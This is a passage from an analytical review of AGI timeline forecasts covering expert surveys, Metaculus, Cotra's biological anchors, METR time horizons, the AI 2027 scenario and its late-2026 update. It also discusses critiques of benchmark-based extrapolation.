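Looser definitions of AGI produce even earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is small and may not be representative. Nearly 6% said superintelligence already existed, so at least some respondents were using the terms loosely.

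The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, reportedly predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. It isn't in the table because it has no definition to list in the second column.

| Event | Core of the definition | Respondents | Asked | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence | Does most professions as well as a typical person | AI experts | 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 |
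| AI Impacts' HLMI | Does every task better and more cheaply | 2,778 researchers in all | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' full automation of labour | Could do every occupation better and more cheaply | The same survey | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | As in 2023 | 1,580 researchers in all | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' full automation of labour | As in 2023 | The same survey | December 2024 | 2098 |
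| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2050; 2047 (both only if it happens before 2100) |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Passes four tests, including the SAT and a video game | About 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus's first general AI system | Passes a long conversation, exams and a robotics test | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |
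| Cybernews' AGI | Matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers | October 2026 | Three to five years away |

### Disagreement about definitions and about facts

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions cause some but not all of the disagreement about AGI dates. They separate three events that people often treat as one: a capable system first exists, companies use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or international politics. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after first adopting electricity. Software spreads faster, so the delay may be shorter this time.

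The distinction is useful but hard to maintain. At one point, Sarma and colleagues mistakenly give AI Impacts' HLMI the much weaker definition from Müller and Bostrom, although their summary describes it correctly. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised. If specialists writing about definitions can confuse two of them, readers of a headline date are likely to do so too.

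Experts disagree about what AI will do even when they agree on what the question means. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a few famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, so there is little room to argue about which problems count. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of about 81% or higher, and another quarter gave about 30% or lower.

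More discussion doesn't necessarily lead people to agree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts on particular risks exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed substantially about the dangers of AI.

Nearly all the dates have moved earlier. Metaculus's median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and AI Impacts' medians for both of its events also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence. But researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users read the same news and one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their opinions separately.

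### The record of earlier predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that people in the past tended to predict human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the prediction. If everybody says "twenty years" in both 1970 and 1995, the answers contain little information about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the finding depends on a limited set of predictions.

AI Impacts' surveys can be used to check whether this habit continues:

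| Survey | Median for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The figure in the last column has fallen by 27 years in eight years. It would have stayed roughly constant if researchers had merely been repeating a comfortable number, so they were responding to something, most obviously the much better language models that arrived around the end of 2022. The two latest figures do fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range, which could mean that researchers have now reached the distance at which predictions usually stay. Another survey or two would help to settle this.

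On shorter-term questions, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, scored his own and several groups' forecasts for the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
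| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

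Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company executives were mostly slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. That delay is small for a short forecast, but if the same factor applied to a promise of AGI in two years, AGI could take six.

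Two of Todd's own formal forecasts were clear misses that predicted much slower progress than occurred. In three others, the outcome was within his stated range or on course to be. He attributes the misses to two mistakes. He expected progress to slow partway back towards its pre-2024 pace, and he misread how benchmark scores rise. A model that improves from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same amount of progress next time may take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. Low scores therefore make a benchmark look further from being solved than it is.

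AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd thinks the solution is probably right but says formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

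The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar view of its own panel, saying in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, the evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own. The questions also overlap, because a large improvement in a model's reasoning raises its scores in both mathematics and programming and increases subscription sales. One unexpected burst of progress could therefore explain most of the misses in the table.

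### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Someone who forecasts benchmarks well understands how quickly measurable abilities improve, which an AGI date partly depends on. People who expected slow progress have repeatedly had to revise their forecasts, and that should carry some weight. When experts have underestimated the speed of progress on nearly every technical question resolved so far, it is reasonable to suspect that their AGI dates are also too late and to move one's own estimate earlier.

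But there is no good way to calculate how far to move it. Todd expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years after he made the forecast, and models came close in about one year. Dividing the wait for AGI by five as well would cut it from 24 years to about five, but that would make sense only if the remaining obstacles resembled FrontierMath problems. Many of the tasks that the strict definitions require, such as running a project for a year or handling an upset client, have no answer that a program can check, and AI may improve at them much more slowly.

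The same forecasters underestimated how quickly models' test scores would rise, but they were roughly right about the economy. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Metaculus's AGI questions consist largely of tests, so a habit of underestimating test results bears on them directly, except for the model car. AI Impacts' date for full automation of labour depends on the last occupation that machines learn to do, and no benchmark forecast that has come due so far covered anything like that.

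## Dates from computing power and measured trends

Some forecasters, instead of surveying people, calculate when a steadily growing quantity, such as computing power or the length of tasks that AI can complete, will reach a chosen level. Recent calculations mostly give dates between 2027 and the early 2030s, earlier than nearly all the survey medians. The arithmetic is easy to check, but it is much harder to show that reaching the chosen level would bring about the forecast event. The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, and figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests.

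### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy builds directly on the hardware argument, which Moravec and Bostrom used to estimate when a computer could run as fast as a brain. Cotra instead estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do this, she estimated how many operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and how many operations developers could afford in each later year.

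Nobody knows how much computation general intelligence requires. Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount is enough, and used six "anchors" to guess that amount. The medians and weights below come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
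| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

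The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it made the problem look too easy. It implied a substantial chance that a program trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a roundworm.

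The four anchors in between multiply three numbers:

training operations = operations per subjective second × horizon × number of training examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, which for text is three or four words. The horizon is how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take a year for a model that runs a company. Lengthening the horizon from one second to a million seconds multiplies the computation needed for training by a million, so Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

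The second half of the forecast projects what developers can afford. Cotra assumed that:

- better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years;
- the price of an operation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold;
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

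Together these gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the main graphs in isolation. One reader replied that the framework was more valuable than the numbers, since someone who expected data to be the bottleneck could put that into the same model and get a later date.

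In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2030 to 15% and moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. AI had improved faster than she expected, and she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which explains part of the shift.

### How the anchors have held up

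Cotra was right that AI would keep improving as developers spent more on computation, and she was close on how fast spending would grow and prices would fall. Her large mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected their efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it tripled every year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Effective computing power (operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them) has therefore grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

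Getting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ takes roughly 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives 2041, and roughly 11 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Tom Davidson's extended version of her model, published in 2023, gives a median of 2030 with the measured growth rates.

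Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed standard halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She set her estimate below that rate because researchers can tune programs to a narrow, well-defined test more easily than to general ability. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on the hardest tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, which suggests a higher estimate.

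The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That objection turned out not to matter much. But he also noted that Cotra, by her own account, had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and the error was in her treatment of algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued that the forecast was overconfident because she had used single values where she should have used ranges. This seems right, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

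Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the forecasting method itself. He thought the amount of computation the brain uses did not indicate how much an unknown future AI method would need, and that if existing AI methods could not succeed until the 2050s, people would invent better ones before then. No new method has replaced the one Cotra assumed, though her date now looks too late.

Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting a couple of inputs gives a date close to what forecasters now believe, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the forecasters could be wrong too. The past six years have tested Cotra's growth rates, but her anchors will remain untested until somebody trains a transformative model or passes 10³⁴ operations without getting one.

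### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, while Cotra's horizon concerns how long training feedback takes. The two can differ because a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can still complete tasks that take people hours.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, in many cases by having people do it. It then runs a model on all of them and fits the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with human time in place of difficulty:

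P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

If h is 16 hours and β is 0.7, the model completes 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore four hours. These numbers roughly describe Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The hours measure how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish much sooner.

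### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour horizon must double log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4, times to reach it. The doubling time is 89 days in METR's data since 2024 and about seven months (207 days in this calculation) in its longer record since 2019. If the count starts in May 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in March 2027 at the faster rate and April 2028 at the slower one.

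Stricter success rates give later dates. The last row of this table follows from the formula and is not something METR has measured.

| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to a month | Date at 89 days each | Date at 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5.4 | August 2027 | May 2029 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 9.9 | October 2028 | December 2031 |

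An earlier extrapolation shows how quickly such dates can move. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* assumed that horizons would double every 170 days and calculated that in four years models would complete 80% of month-long tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes at the start. That horizon rose to four hours within about nine months. This is more than three doublings, and the assumed rate would have produced fewer than two.

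The starting point of 16 hours is doubtful, though. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks. Suppose the reading depended on ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and the model passed five. If it passed one more, the curve above would put its horizon at 24 hours instead of 16. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale becomes unreliable once a model passes nearly all the tasks. Adding tasks is slow and expensive, since somebody has to write a week-long problem and measure how long a person takes to solve it.

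Even if the trend continues exactly, it only implies that by March 2027 a machine will complete half of the month-long tasks of a certain kind. A date for AGI also requires a claim about what such a machine could do on other kinds of tasks.

### Objections to the tasks and the success rate

Nathan Witkin objects to the tasks behind METR's graph and to the human times attached to them. If the people METR timed were slow, or the tasks were unlike real work, then "16 hours" is an exaggeration. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its times are for a generally skilled programmer, and it has estimated that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster.

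Forecasters can answer that an error by a constant factor hardly affects the trend. If every horizon is ten times too long, the month-long milestone arrives 3.3 doublings later, a delay of ten months at the faster rate and nearly two years at the slower one. But if the gap between tests and real work grows with task length, the error isn't constant, and the true doubling time is longer than 89 days.

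Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate because few employers could use a worker who fails half the time. The usual reply is that METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar pace. But many jobs need much better than 80%. On the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only ten minutes at 99%. That figure is hard to check with METR's tasks, because a few faulty tasks would keep even a perfect model below 99%. Marcus's objection is weaker for AI research, where a team can run ten attempts and keep the one that works, if it can tell which one that is.

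### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues turned trends of this kind into a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates its own research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

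*AI 2027* takes its title from its authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median to 2028 by publication. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, a co-author, suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

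Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) why a story made only of the most likely events would mislead. If an enormous change has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, so a writer who followed that rule would never include it. Yet the chance that it has happened passes 50% after 23 months. This is a good defence of writing a dramatic scenario, but it also means that readers can't take the story's dates as the authors' forecast.

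The authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Much of that score came from benchmarks and data-centre construction. They estimated that AI's speedup of AI research, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of what they had predicted. AI companies' revenue did better, at 80%, and later overtook the prediction.

Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July after corrections to the team's model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier. Its original model had used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding.

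### The update of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, the same group moved its dates forward by years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI researcher:** roughly the point at which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

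Everyone on the team now expected the first to arrive in 2027, and their probabilities for the second arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the first only a 50% chance before 2029.

They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
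| Extend researchers' reports of how much more productive AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect on research of each extra point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

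The first four methods extrapolate trends without allowing for AI speeding up its own improvement, so their dates could be too late. The self-reports, however, may be exaggerated. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if the feedback loop sustains itself, and published estimates do not settle whether it would.

The six pieces of evidence in the table overlap a great deal. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report on Anthropic the biggest single reason for the change. The report supplies the 1.7 in the last row, and the method based on index points also depends on it. The automation levels are Anthropic's too. If the company's recent progress turns out to be unusual, or METR misjudged its cause, several of these dates will all move later.

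The last row also shows how sensitive the result is. Even Kokotajlo's version of the full model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to AI making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The team kept only the few runs that matched. When they also required that AI had made progress only 1.2 times as fast in May, the predicted dates became later, because the remaining runs had slower growth. Selecting runs is a standard way to use new evidence, but it doesn't repair a model that is wrong, which is one explanation for why this one gave so little chance to what METR reports. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not reach a firm conclusion.

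At the low end of METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, a factor of 1.3, AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, which is roughly what some forecasters had expected for this year. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted between 1.15 and 1.3.

All the dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the update by Lifland and colleagues calls for companies to pause or slow down development. If companies do so and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

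### Other forecasts around METR's report

Earlier in 2026, forecasters using much of the same evidence had given later dates. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031 and to beat people at every job by around 2033. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June, Alexander gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He cited METR's time horizons among his reasons, and said that nobody, himself included, knew how fast AI would improve once it did its own research.

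Paul Christiano gave a much more alarming forecast in November. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow down. Christiano co-invented the technique of training language models on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He described superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. This is close to Bostrom's definition and far more demanding than the standard of a superhuman AI researcher.

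Christiano said he had changed his mind because of how well AI had recently performed on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of recent reports by METR and Anthropic on the pace of progress. He had underestimated the speed of AI before, and considers this his most obvious forecasting mistake.

In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that there was a high risk of AI taking control from people within three years, but said that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events could supply a number for it. Any figure, including his own, is somebody's opinion. Much of the AI Futures forecast is opinion too, since its authors looked at all the methods and then made a judgement.

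These forecasts are also less independent than they appear. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world of people who fear AI catastrophe, and reports that most of them still expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. It quotes Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra and Christiano are married. They may well be right, but their agreement adds little to the evidence they share, as is also true of the surveys and Metaculus.

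### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes that AI's test results show how well it will perform at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, he used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how often their AI succeeds at tasks inside the companies. He found that the AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools.

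For comparison, he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, using the rule that a gain of about five points doubles the 80% horizon. The resulting horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast were more than 100 times too long. METR's allowance for experts who know their own projects accounts for only a factor of ten.

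A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant it would delay the forecasts by 15 months at the faster rate or nearly three years at the slower. Naam accepts that exponential growth overcomes such gaps quickly. His more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Growth from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month takes 9.3 doublings, which would be complete in early 2029 if the length doubles every 89 days, early 2032 if it doubles every 207 days, and 2036 if it doubles once a year. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish which rate is right.

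The forecasters have some good answers. *AI 2027* said from the start that the tasks AI can complete might be much shorter in real work than in METR's tests, as Naam acknowledges. People at an AI company also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may try harder ones as models improve, which would hold down the success rate. The November update relies mainly on how much faster Anthropic's research is going, not on task lengths. An AI that can be trusted only with 16-minute jobs might still speed up research a great deal if people give it thousands of them and combine the results.

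That last answer makes the measured acceleration at Anthropic even more important, but Naam questions that too. He thinks much of the company's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. If most of it came from spending, the 1.7 figure is too high, and the dates Lifland and colleagues derived from it are too early. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing success rates by task length, as OpenAI and Google have done, along with the evidence it removed from METR's report.
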